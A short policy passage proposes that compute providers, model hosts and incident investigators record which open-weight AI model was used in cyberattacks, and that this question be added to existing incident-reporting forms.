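Reports from developers are even less useful for open-weight models, because a developer can report only what it learns from the press, the police or its users. But a company that rents out computers or hosts an open-weight model may notice an attack in progress, and investigators who examine a victim's network may recover the attacker's software. Governments could ask both to record which model the attacker used. Several countries already require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks, so adding this question to the reporting form would be an easy first step.
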